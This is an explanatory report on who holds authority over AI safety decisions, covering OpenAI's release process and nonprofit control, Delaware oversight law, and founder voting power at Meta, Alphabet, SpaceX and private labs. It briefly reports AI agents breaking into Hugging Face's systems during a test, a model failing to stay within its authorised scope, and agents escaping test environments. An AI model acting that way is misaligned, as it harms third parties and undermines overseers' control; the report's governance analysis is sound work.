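# Who controls safety decisions at AI research organisations: founders, boards and independent oversight

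## What a safety decision is and who can legally take it

A safety decision is an AI research organisation's choice, based at least partly on risk, to train a system, use it internally, release it, restrict it, pause work on it or publish findings about it. Government review of new models is voluntary for American developers, so they make most of these decisions themselves. Company law then determines whether final authority lies with the executives, the directors above them or the people who choose the directors.

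### One release, from the testers to the board

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The decision started with test results described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Experts set the model against a hardened web browser, and it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides.

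Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), results like these go to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which can recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, and may do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee may review the decision and demand information, and the full board may reverse the decision. OpenAI's nonprofit parent appoints the board's directors.

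OpenAI delayed Astra, then released it with the most advanced cybersecurity functions limited to a small group of testers. It is hard to tell from OpenAI's own account who decided this. *Path to Astra* and the launch-day post, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), use "we" throughout, and neither mentions the chief executive, the advisory group or the board. The chain of authority described above comes from an April 2025 text that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

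### The decisions that reach a board, and those that may not

Releasing a model is the most public kind of safety decision, but there are others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a company can make mistakes at any of these stages.

The earliest safety decisions are about training. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It restarted one large run only on 28 August, under new security requirements. Internal use needs a separate decision because a capable model can do damage from inside the developer's network before any customer uses it. OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend, and a bad result can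 block internal use.

A release can be partial. In June 2026, OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 to only a few partners, at the US government's request (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). A company can also call off a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Decisions about publication are the least visible. OpenAI promises to publish test results for major releases but reserves the right to redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property, so somebody has to choose what to leave out.

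Directors are informed about releases more reliably than about other safety decisions. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI commits its leadership to briefing the board committee on safety evaluations for major model releases. Management also presents the committee with material changes to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy written to satisfy Californian and European law. The stated purpose is "oversight", with no mention of approval. The decision-making rules in the Preparedness Framework contain no comparable routine for training runs, internal use or publication. The committee can demand reports on any of these, but it has to know that there is something to ask about.

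### Shareholders, directors and officers

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose law separates owning a company from running it. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters such as mergers, but they have no general right to give instructions about products. The directors, acting as a board, have the legal authority to manage the company or to direct others who manage it. They appoint officers, such as the chief executive, and delegate most decisions to them. A chief executive who approves a model is therefore using authority that the board has delegated and can withdraw.

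An independent director is a board member who does not work for the company or materially depend on it in some other way, though each rulebook sets its own test. Under US stock-exchange rules, a controlled company is one in which a single person, group or firm holds more than half of the votes for directors. The exchanges exempt these companies from several requirements, including the requirement that most directors be independent. A controlled company's independent directors may have no ties to management and still owe their seats to the controlling holder.

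Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties, which legally oblige them to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they act. The duty of loyalty forbids them to enrich themselves at the company's expense or knowingly neglect their jobs.

Two legal forms change whom these duties serve. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company, the directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit written into its charter. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, is a PBC whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside counsel and helped design the arrangement, treat this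 form as only a first step, to which Anthropic added a trust with the power to elect most of the board. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that PBC status gives directors "a flexibility, not a mandate". He said shareholders would find it harder to sue a board that put safety before profit, but he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that put profit before safety.

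A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a for-profit company, usually by appointing its directors. The charity's own directors must serve its charitable purpose, and profit is a means to that purpose. The parent's duties are therefore formally stricter than those of a public benefit corporation (PBC), but how much they bind in practice depends on who can enforce them.

### Why courts rarely step in, and what directors must still watch

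If a board approves a model that then does serious damage, a shareholder who sues will face the business judgment rule. Under this rule, Delaware judges presume that directors acted loyally, in good faith and with reasonable care, and do not ask whether the decision was wise. One reason is that judges review the decision years later, knowing how it ended, and have never run the business. Another is that directors who had to pay for every risk that turned out badly would stop taking risks, including ones their shareholders want. The presumption does not hold if directors had a personal stake in the outcome or acted in bad faith.

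Directors do have a duty to monitor, which comes from a 1996 Delaware Court of Chancery decision about a company called Caremark. Lawyers still call suits over this duty Caremark claims. According to Thompson Coburn's *Why Mission Critical Risks Create Liability for Corporate Directors*, directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they consciously ignore red flags that the system is failing. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that the duty to monitor is part of the duty of loyalty. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that this classification affects directors' financial liability, because company charters routinely excuse them from paying for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

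The same court made the duty more specific in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had no board-level system for monitoring food safety. The court held that the board had to oversee this risk directly because it is "mission critical" for a food company. Delaware's judges have never clearly defined what else counts as mission critical, according to *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics. But it would be strange if severe harm from its own models did not count for a company whose whole business is building them.

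Plaintiffs seldom win Caremark claims. Sidley's *Board's Good-Faith Oversight of “Mission Critical” Risks Insulates Directors from “Caremark” Claim* (2022) counts five cases in the three years from 2019 in which Delaware courts refused to dismiss such claims, enough to make lawyers wonder whether the standard had loosened. A contributor to the CLS Blue Sky Blog noted that a claim against Meta's leadership reached trial in July 2025, perhaps the first in Delaware's history involving a public company's director to do so.

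A ruling of 13 August 2026 about the aircraft maker Boeing shows how much a board can hear about a danger without becoming liable for it. In January 2024 a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed its bolts to repair earlier defects and had not put them back or recorded the removal. Shareholders alleged that the directors had ignored dozens of warnings. Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the case. According to Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, she reasoned that the complaint spent ninety-five pages on routine reports to the board, which were evidence that the directors were doing their job. Some of the supposed red flags had nothing to do with door plugs, and the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm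 represented Boeing, stress in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that directors may weigh business risks as they see fit but may not knowingly have the company break the law.

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis's *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026). Directors also have less guidance on AI than in other fields. Securities rules set requirements for a public company's audit committee, whereas AI regulation remains fragmented, as Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* observes. Still, the Boeing reasoning applies fairly easily to AI. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for mission-critical risks, keep escalation routes open and record how they engaged with what they heard.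 An AI developer's board that did all this, and then in good faith let management release a model that caused a disaster, would probably have met its duty. Directors are under strong legal pressure to monitor risks, but the law rarely obliges them to stop anything unless they know that going ahead is illegal.

### Four questions for any arrangement

Because the law leaves so much to the board and its delegates, the details of each company's arrangement carry most of the weight. Four questions bring them out:

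1. Who decides?
2. Who can overrule the decision?
3. Who can remove the person who decides?
4. Who sees the evidence?

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can overrule that decision. Outsiders sometimes gain a say that no company document provides for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer". McNeal links this to an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily submit models for review.

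The board can also remove the chief executive, but this power has little effect if the board cannot withstand the reaction. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days. The chief executive's advisers on risk are also vulnerable to removal. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, and members serve one-year terms, so they need the leadership's goodwill to stay on.

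Outsiders tend to overlook where a board gets its evidence. If a board can reverse any decision but learns the test results from the executive whose decision it is reviewing, it depends on that executive's candour. OpenAI's safety committee can require further reports, and employees may request summaries of the results and of the advisory group's recommendations. Staff can also bypass management, at some real or feared risk to themselves. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed published an open letter to the board and its safety committee about monitoring advanced models and protecting open discussion. They warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information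 and were not dismissed for raising concerns. Whichever account is right, an open letter is a weak way for a board to get evidence from researchers.

### The case for founder control

Founder control is the power of one or more founders to settle a decision, or to choose the people who settle it, whatever other owners want. Its defenders can argue that founders know more about the systems than outside directors do. Whether Astra was safe to release depended on questions such as how hard the testers had tried to break its safeguards, and whether good behaviour in a simulation would carry over to real use. A founder who has worked on these systems for years and talks to the testers every week can probe such claims better than a part-time director who reads a summary. Boeing's experience also gives reason to doubt that outside directors are a reliable safeguard. The company overhauled its safety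 reporting after two fatal crashes, and its board received reports for three years, but the bolts still went missing.

A leader with undisputed authority can also halt work quickly, without first getting a majority to agree, which matters when agents break out of a test environment and the work has to stop at once.

The most serious argument for founder control concerns investors. Israel told TIME that a company gains commercially from each extra week its best model is on the market and gains confidence in the model's safety from each extra week of testing, so the two are at least theoretically in tension. Investors bear the cost of waiting directly. Directors who depend on investors' votes may resist for a while, but OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 and restored Altman under pressure from its main investor, Microsoft, from venture capitalists and from staff with valuable equity. A founder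 with a majority of the votes can shelve a profitable product without explanation and stay in charge. This would make the founder a mission guardian, someone with the power to override investors for the sake of the company's stated mission, and perhaps a sturdier one than any committee.

The argument depends on what the founder wants. The same votes protect a founder who prefers to skip the testing.

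### The case for independent oversight

Advocates of independent oversight can accept the points above about investors and apply them to founders too. A founder usually gains wealth or reputation from a launch, as well as an advantage over rivals. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive accepts the remaining risk of "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of the people who would suffer that harm have no vote in the company. Decisions can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith, because people who badly want to launch tend to treat doubtful evidence as permission.

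Founders can also be mistaken. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, so the evidence for any release has a known gap that expertise does not close. A second judge with no stake in the answer might catch an error that a founder has talked himself into. If an overseer wrongly delays a model, the company can release it later, but nobody can undo a mass-casualty attack that a wrongly released model made possible.

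Some advocates doubt that anyone inside the company can be independent enough. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who as OpenAI directors voted to remove Altman, argued in *The Economist*, in a passage that TIME quotes, that self-regulation without external oversight will be unenforceable under the pressure of profit. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving the model but objects that a private company should not have made that choice. On that view, a good outcome does not justify the arrangement, because the same people could have chosen otherwise and nobody outside would have had a say.

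Founders find succession the hardest objection to answer, because their own sincerity does not resolve it. Control comes with shares and board seats, which can outlast the convictions of the person who first held them. Founders die, sell their shares, fall out with each other and change their minds. Whoever inherits or buys their votes may get the same freedom from investors and overseers without having given anyone a reason to trust them with it.

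## How founders keep control through votes and board seats

A founder with most of a company's votes can choose its directors, and through them everyone else with formal authority over safety decisions. Few founders of large AI companies still own most of the shares, because they sell stock to pay for computers and staff. Many keep control anyway by giving their own shares more votes than the shares they sell.

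### How a small stake becomes a majority

A supervoting share carries more votes than an ordinary share of the same economic value. Typically, the public buys Class A shares with one vote each, while the founders hold Class B shares with ten.

Suppose a founder holds a fraction b of all the company's shares, each with k votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote. Per share in the company, the founder casts kb votes and the other holders cast 1 − b. The founder's fraction of the total vote is:

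kb / (kb + 1 − b)

Suppose a founder owns a fraction b of a company's shares, and each of those shares has k votes while every other share has one. The founder has a majority of the votes when kb > 1 − b, or b > 1/(k + 1). With ten votes per share, the founder needs just over 1/11 of the shares, or about 9.1%. A founder with 13.5% of the shares gets 1.35 / (1.35 + 0.865), or about 61% of the votes.

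The formula applies when one person holds all the supervoting shares. If several people hold them, each has less power and they may need to agree. The founder's fraction of the votes shrinks whenever the company issues new voting shares to investors or staff, so even a founder with ten votes per share can eventually fall below the threshold.

### Meta: one founder with a majority

Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta, which owns Facebook and develops its own AI models, and is its chairman and chief executive. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), he controls about 342 million of the company's 2.54 billion shares, or 13.5%, which give him 60.8% of the votes. This matches the formula's result almost exactly. Founders' shares usually drop to one vote each when sold. If his did, he could sell about 110 million of them, nearly a third of his holding, before losing his majority.

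Zuckerberg can approve, delay or cancel a model. The board could legally overrule him or dismiss him as chief executive, but he could vote its members out at the next annual election.

Meta classes eleven of its twelve board nominees for 2026 as independent, although as a controlled company it does not need a majority of independent directors. Several of the eleven run companies that buy advertising from Meta or sell it services, and the board decided that these ties do not impair their judgement. An audit and privacy committee oversees product compliance, including for generative AI, but its listed duties do not include approving or stopping a release.

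In May 2026, a proposal to end Meta's unequal voting structure won 26.5% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. Attendance figures that Meta (2026) filed after the meeting imply that Zuckerberg held about two-thirds of the votes represented there. If he voted against the proposal, more than three-quarters of the other votes must have supported it. The proposal was only a request to the board, so it would not have been binding even with a majority.

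Two safety proposals at Meta would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes. A request for a report on oversight of AI data won 10.2% of the vote, or roughly 30% of the votes that were not Zuckerberg's. A proposal to link executives' pay to child safety won 3.4%, or about a tenth of the other votes. Most of Meta's outside investors apparently want equal votes, but far fewer want to use them to press the company on safety. Anyone who expects "one share, one vote" to make an AI developer more careful needs a reason to think these investors would vote differently once their votes counted.

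### Alphabet: two founders who have to agree

Alphabet owns Google and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, whose founders once sought more autonomy from their parent company. According to Alphabet's proxy statement (Alphabet, 2026), Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes respectively. Together they have a majority of 52.7% with about 11% of the voting shares.

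Alphabet also has Class C shares, which carry no votes. It pays its directors and executives partly in these shares, so the awards don't dilute the founders' votes.

Neither founder runs the company. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, holds less than 1% of the votes, so unlike Zuckerberg he can be removed against his will. If Pichai wanted to release a model that Page and Brin thought dangerous, they could use their seats on the board to press it to stop him, and replace directors who refused. They could also replace directors who held up a model that the founders wanted to release.

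The founders' control of Alphabet depends on Page and Brin agreeing. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. If Page and Brin disagreed about a director, each would need roughly half of everyone else's votes to prevail, so outside shareholders could decide the outcome. Meta's outside shareholders cannot do this while Zuckerberg keeps his voting majority.

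When the founders agree, outside shareholders have little chance of winning a vote. In June 2026, Alphabet's shareholders voted on proposals on board oversight of AI and equal voting, according to Boardroom Alpha, and both failed. Alphabet's board had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. It oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, which could include risks from a dangerous model, though Alphabet's summary of the committee's remit does not mention AI.

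### SpaceX and xAI: a founder whom the board cannot dismiss

Elon Musk started xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation (PBC). It had reportedly given up that status by May 2024. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI acquired the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX describes both as deals between companies under common control. xAI is now part of the AI division of SpaceX, a Texas corporation.

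If the reports are right, xAI's history shows that a public benefit corporation (PBC) charter offers little protection by itself. A founder with enough votes to amend the charter can remove the public benefit from it without anyone else's agreement.

Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its shares went on sale to the public in June 2026, and about 82% afterwards, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX granted him 1.3 billion restricted shares that depend on a Mars colony of a million people and on data centres in space, and The Texas Lawbook notes that he can already vote these shares, though he has not earned them yet. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, said he had "found a way to hack the normal rules of corporate organization."

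SpaceX also has rules that protect Musk's control more firmly than ten-vote shares alone would. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of its prospectus, Class B holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, and keep this right as long as any Class B share exists. Whoever holds most of the Class B shares therefore chooses most of the directors, however small a fraction of the company those shares become, so the 1/11 threshold does not apply to control of the board.

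Only Class B holders can remove Musk as director, chairman or chief executive. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor quoted in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, called this "not common", because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive. If Musk wanted to release a version of Grok that SpaceX's directors considered unsafe, they might vote to stop the release, but they could not dismiss him for going ahead, and he could remove most of them in response.

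The board may also struggle to get evidence. SpaceX does not plan to have a majority of independent directors, and it warns that some directors have ties to Musk's other companies. It also says it is still setting up the management structure, controls and procedures that its AI division needs.

SpaceX shareholders who want to sue face unusually high barriers. Claims like Delaware's Caremark claims are normally derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. SpaceX requires shareholders to hold at least 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, to bring one. A federal court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company. Texas's statutory business judgment rule also requires a plaintiff to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing breach of law. Shareholders with claims of their own cannot combine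 them in a class action, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*.

Protest votes like those at Meta will also be rare. To put a proposal to a vote, shareholders must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Musk has more than 67% of the votes, so nobody can meet the second condition without soliciting him.

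The Texas Lawbook reported that large investors objected to the structure before the sale. In May 2026, the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and California's public pension fund wrote to SpaceX about six features, including permanent supervoting shares and the limits on removing Musk. The sale went ahead with the structure in place.

### Founders of private companies

The founder of a private company may have just as much control, but outsiders find it harder to check. Private companies do not publish proxy statements, so most of what is known about their voting arrangements comes from the press.

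Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Journalists reported in 2025 that her vote on its board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. If n other directors have one vote each, for example, a founder with n + 1 votes wins even when they all disagree.

A weighted board vote gives a founder more direct control than supervoting shares do. If directors defied Zuckerberg, he might have to wait for an election to replace them, whereas a founder with the deciding board vote can't be outvoted by the board. If the reports are accurate and the arrangement still stands, Murati could approve or block a release even if every other director disagreed. The other directors could question her or resign, and investors could refuse her more money.

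Safe Superintelligence is harder to assess because it has not published how its votes are divided. Outsiders cannot readily tell whether Ilya Sutskever, the former OpenAI chief scientist who co-founded it in 2024, could be outvoted. Sutskever presented the company's lack of near-term products as a protection against commercial pressure. Having nothing to sell gives the company less reason to rush a release, but someone still has to keep to that plan when investors want a return.

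Both founders had seen OpenAI's board remove its chief executive in 2023, and Sutskever had voted for the removal. Neither chose a mission guardian when setting up a new company. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) takes this point from a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who doubt that such guardians work. Two companies are a small sample, and their founders may have preferred to keep the power themselves.

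Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, may not need shares with extra votes to control it. Liang, who made his money running a hedge fund, reportedly controlled about 84% of the company in early 2025, though new investors may have reduced that figure since. An owner with a stake that large can settle a safety decision with ordinary shares, and has no large group of outside shareholders pressing for quick returns. The Chinese government is the obvious body that could stop him.

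### Sunset clauses and succession

A sunset clause ends supervoting rights after a set time or a particular event. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, wants these rights to end within seven years of a company's first public share sale, unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. In a letter to SpaceX days before its own public share sale, CII (2026) objected that the company's Class B rights had no time limit. Proposals described in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* and *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* also suggest a seven-year phase-out, but would let the board justify another period.

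A time limit on founder control addresses concerns about the founder's heirs or a change in the founder's convictions, but it also transfers safety decisions to shareholders. A seven-year limit would have moved control of SpaceX from Musk to its shareholders in 2033, even if he were then holding back a dangerous system that they wanted to sell. The votes at Meta give little reason to assume that shareholders would be more cautious than the founder.

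Some clauses weaken founders' control after a specific event. Anthropic's planned founders' share would begin to lose its power once two or fewer co-founders or their successors remained, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. At SpaceX, a supervoting Class B share generally becomes an ordinary Class A share when its owner transfers it. Some transfers within families and to certain entities are exempt, so relatives who aren't founders could receive supervoting shares.

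Conversion can also shift power to people whom other shareholders never considered, because each time a Class B holder sells, the remaining holders have a larger fraction of the class. SpaceX warns that if Musk lost his majority of Class B, another holder or group could gain the power to elect most of the board. That holder or group might own a small part of the company and have no interest in AI safety.

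At Meta, directors chosen under Mark Zuckerberg could keep making safety decisions for some time after he lost control. If the company's Class B shares fell below half of the total vote, directors would move from one-year terms to staggered three-year terms, with about a third facing election each year. The directors in office would assign themselves to the three groups, and only the board could fill vacancies. With a board of twelve, new majority shareholders would ordinarily need two annual meetings to replace most of the directors.

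Founders can give up daily management and keep their votes, as Page and Brin have done. Musk still runs SpaceX, which says that it is highly dependent on him and that he divides his time among several companies. If he suddenly died or fell ill, the company would need a new chief executive and might face a struggle over his votes at the same time.

### What staff, customers and the state can do

Even a founder who cannot lose a vote needs staff to carry out decisions. SpaceX tells investors that its success depends on retaining key staff and that none of them has a fixed-term contract. Researchers who refuse to work on a reckless project, or who leave together, can delay it more effectively than most shareholders. Staff may also use this power to support the founder, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when they helped to restore Altman. When cautious researchers leave one by one, the founder hears fewer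 objections to later projects.

Large customers have some influence. Anthropic, a competitor in AI, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios. For comparison, SpaceX's total revenue averaged less than $1.6 billion a month in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic could in principle insist on safety conditions, but it needs the computers and might not risk losing them. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* describes the US government as another "very important customer". Government buyers can ask for more testing, but also for faster delivery.

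Regulators can impose requirements on a board that a founder controls. Meta operates under a consent order, a binding settlement, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The order sets independence requirements for members of the audit and privacy committee, and an outside assessor reviews Meta's privacy practices every two years. These requirements apply regardless of Zuckerberg's votes. However, the order covers only privacy, and US regulators have imposed no equivalent on Meta for the safety of its AI models.

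Courts can make a founder's choices expensive, though in Meta's case the lawsuits came only after children had been harmed. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about child safety on its platforms, according to ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that presses companies on social issues. The Straits Times reported that in August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised them at annual meetings. That maximum is more than a fifth of Meta's operating income for 2025, which is large enough to matter to any founder.

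## OpenAI: a nonprofit that appoints the company's board

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI and runs it, but he owns no shares, so he cannot vote directors in and out as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. Most of the charity's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board.

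### 2015: a charity without owners

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shareholders. Donors could stop giving, but they had no vote, and the directors chose their own successors. Altman and Elon Musk were the first co-chairs, and Musk left the board in 2018. A majority of the directors could legally stop any project without consulting anyone who stood to profit from it. But donations could not pay for the computers that larger models needed.

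### 2019: investors with capped profits and no say over directors

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, which OpenAI's *Our structure* describes as a way to scale up research and deployment. Investors and staff could profit from it up to a limit, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. For the first investors, the limit was a hundred times their investment, according to OpenAI's announcement at the time.

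The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors could not elect or remove directors. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI staff, academics and nonprofit leaders, later described this as "full management control". OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes, and barred those directors from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

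Altman became chief executive in 2019, sat on the board and took no equity. According to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had advised him to take some, and Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion in 2026. Altman now calls taking no equity a mistake.

This structure gave strong formal protection against investors. But the directors still needed the investors' money and the staff's cooperation, and they could not stop Altman from returning after they dismissed him in November 2023.

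### The plan that two attorneys general resisted

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. To do so, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state. Jennings began her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser.

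Both officials objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The for-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and drop its profit caps. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta in April to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and plans.

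Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's directors, but they could attach conditions to their money. According to *OpenAI completed restructuring*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese group SoftBank depended on the restructuring and on lifting the caps on investors' returns. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement, which gave Microsoft considerable leverage over the terms. The attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control, but investors got the caps removed.

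When OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. They all now own ordinary equity that rises with the company's value. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up would have left it with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

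Ending the caps also affects safety decisions. Under a cap, an investor who has already earned the maximum gains nothing if the company takes more risk to make more money. A limit of a hundred times the investment was probably too high to influence many everyday choices, but it would have mattered most if OpenAI ever came close to building something both enormously valuable and dangerous.

### Appointing and removing the company's directors

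The Foundation's power over the company comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which only the Foundation holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds those shares. The Foundation has a 26% stake in the company, but it would keep this power however small that stake became. By comparison, Musk's class of shares at SpaceX elects just over half of the board.

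The Foundation can also remove directors, but others apparently can too. Both attorneys general call the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but don't use that word for its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain calls the Foundation's right to fire directors "non-exclusive". If other shareholders also have that right, they could dismiss a director who was holding up a profitable release. They could not choose the replacement, so the Foundation could appoint someone just as cautious, but the new director might be less willing to delay a release, knowing that the previous one had been dismissed.

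The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change the public benefit in its charter, sell the business or a material part of its assets, amend its governance guidelines or issue more Class N shares. The same applies to creating shares that carry a vote on directors, with some exceptions for Class B shares. The exceptions suggest that Class B holders already have some kind of vote on directors. Since they cannot appoint anyone, that vote may be on removing directors.

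The Foundation's board can end these protections by giving up the Class N shares. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors. He can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant governance changes. The agreements give neither official a veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court.

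Several other conditions are meant to keep the state informed. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available to do so twice a year. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board judges whether a director has a relationship that compromises their independence.

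### Mission before money, for safety decisions

The two attorneys general also restricted the balancing of interests that a PBC's directors normally do. On "safety and security issues", OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. PBC status alone would not require this. The rule is in the company's charter, and Delaware law allows a charter to modify how a board uses its powers.

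The rule partly addresses a criticism that Not For Private Gain made before the restructuring. Under the 2019 structure, a charity's board ran the business and owed its duties to the charitable mission in every decision. The campaign warned that a PBC's directors would have no duty to put that mission above investors' interests. The 2025 terms put the mission first again on safety and security, but leave directors to balance it against other interests on everything else.

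Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue, which the memorandum does not define. Suppose OpenAI's board approves a contract that promises a large customer a new model by March. This looks like a sales decision, so the directors are allowed to consider revenue. In February, the testers ask for another month. The directors are not allowed to consider lost revenue when they decide whether the model is safe, but the contract has already given the company a financial reason to refuse. A company makes many similar choices about budgets, hiring and launch dates.

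A director who thinks only about OpenAI's mission, which is for AGI to benefit everyone, may still favour a release. The OpenAI Charter, the organisation's 2018 statement of principles, argues that OpenAI must stay at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology develops. A director could sincerely conclude that humanity is better off if OpenAI releases a risky model before a less careful rival does. The rule excludes the argument that a delay would hurt shareholders, but a director who privately finds that argument persuasive can usually argue for the release in terms of the mission.

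### Who sits on both boards

In June 2026 the Foundation's eight directors were Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also had a vote on the company's board. Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Both attorneys general required the committee's chair to stay off the company's board.

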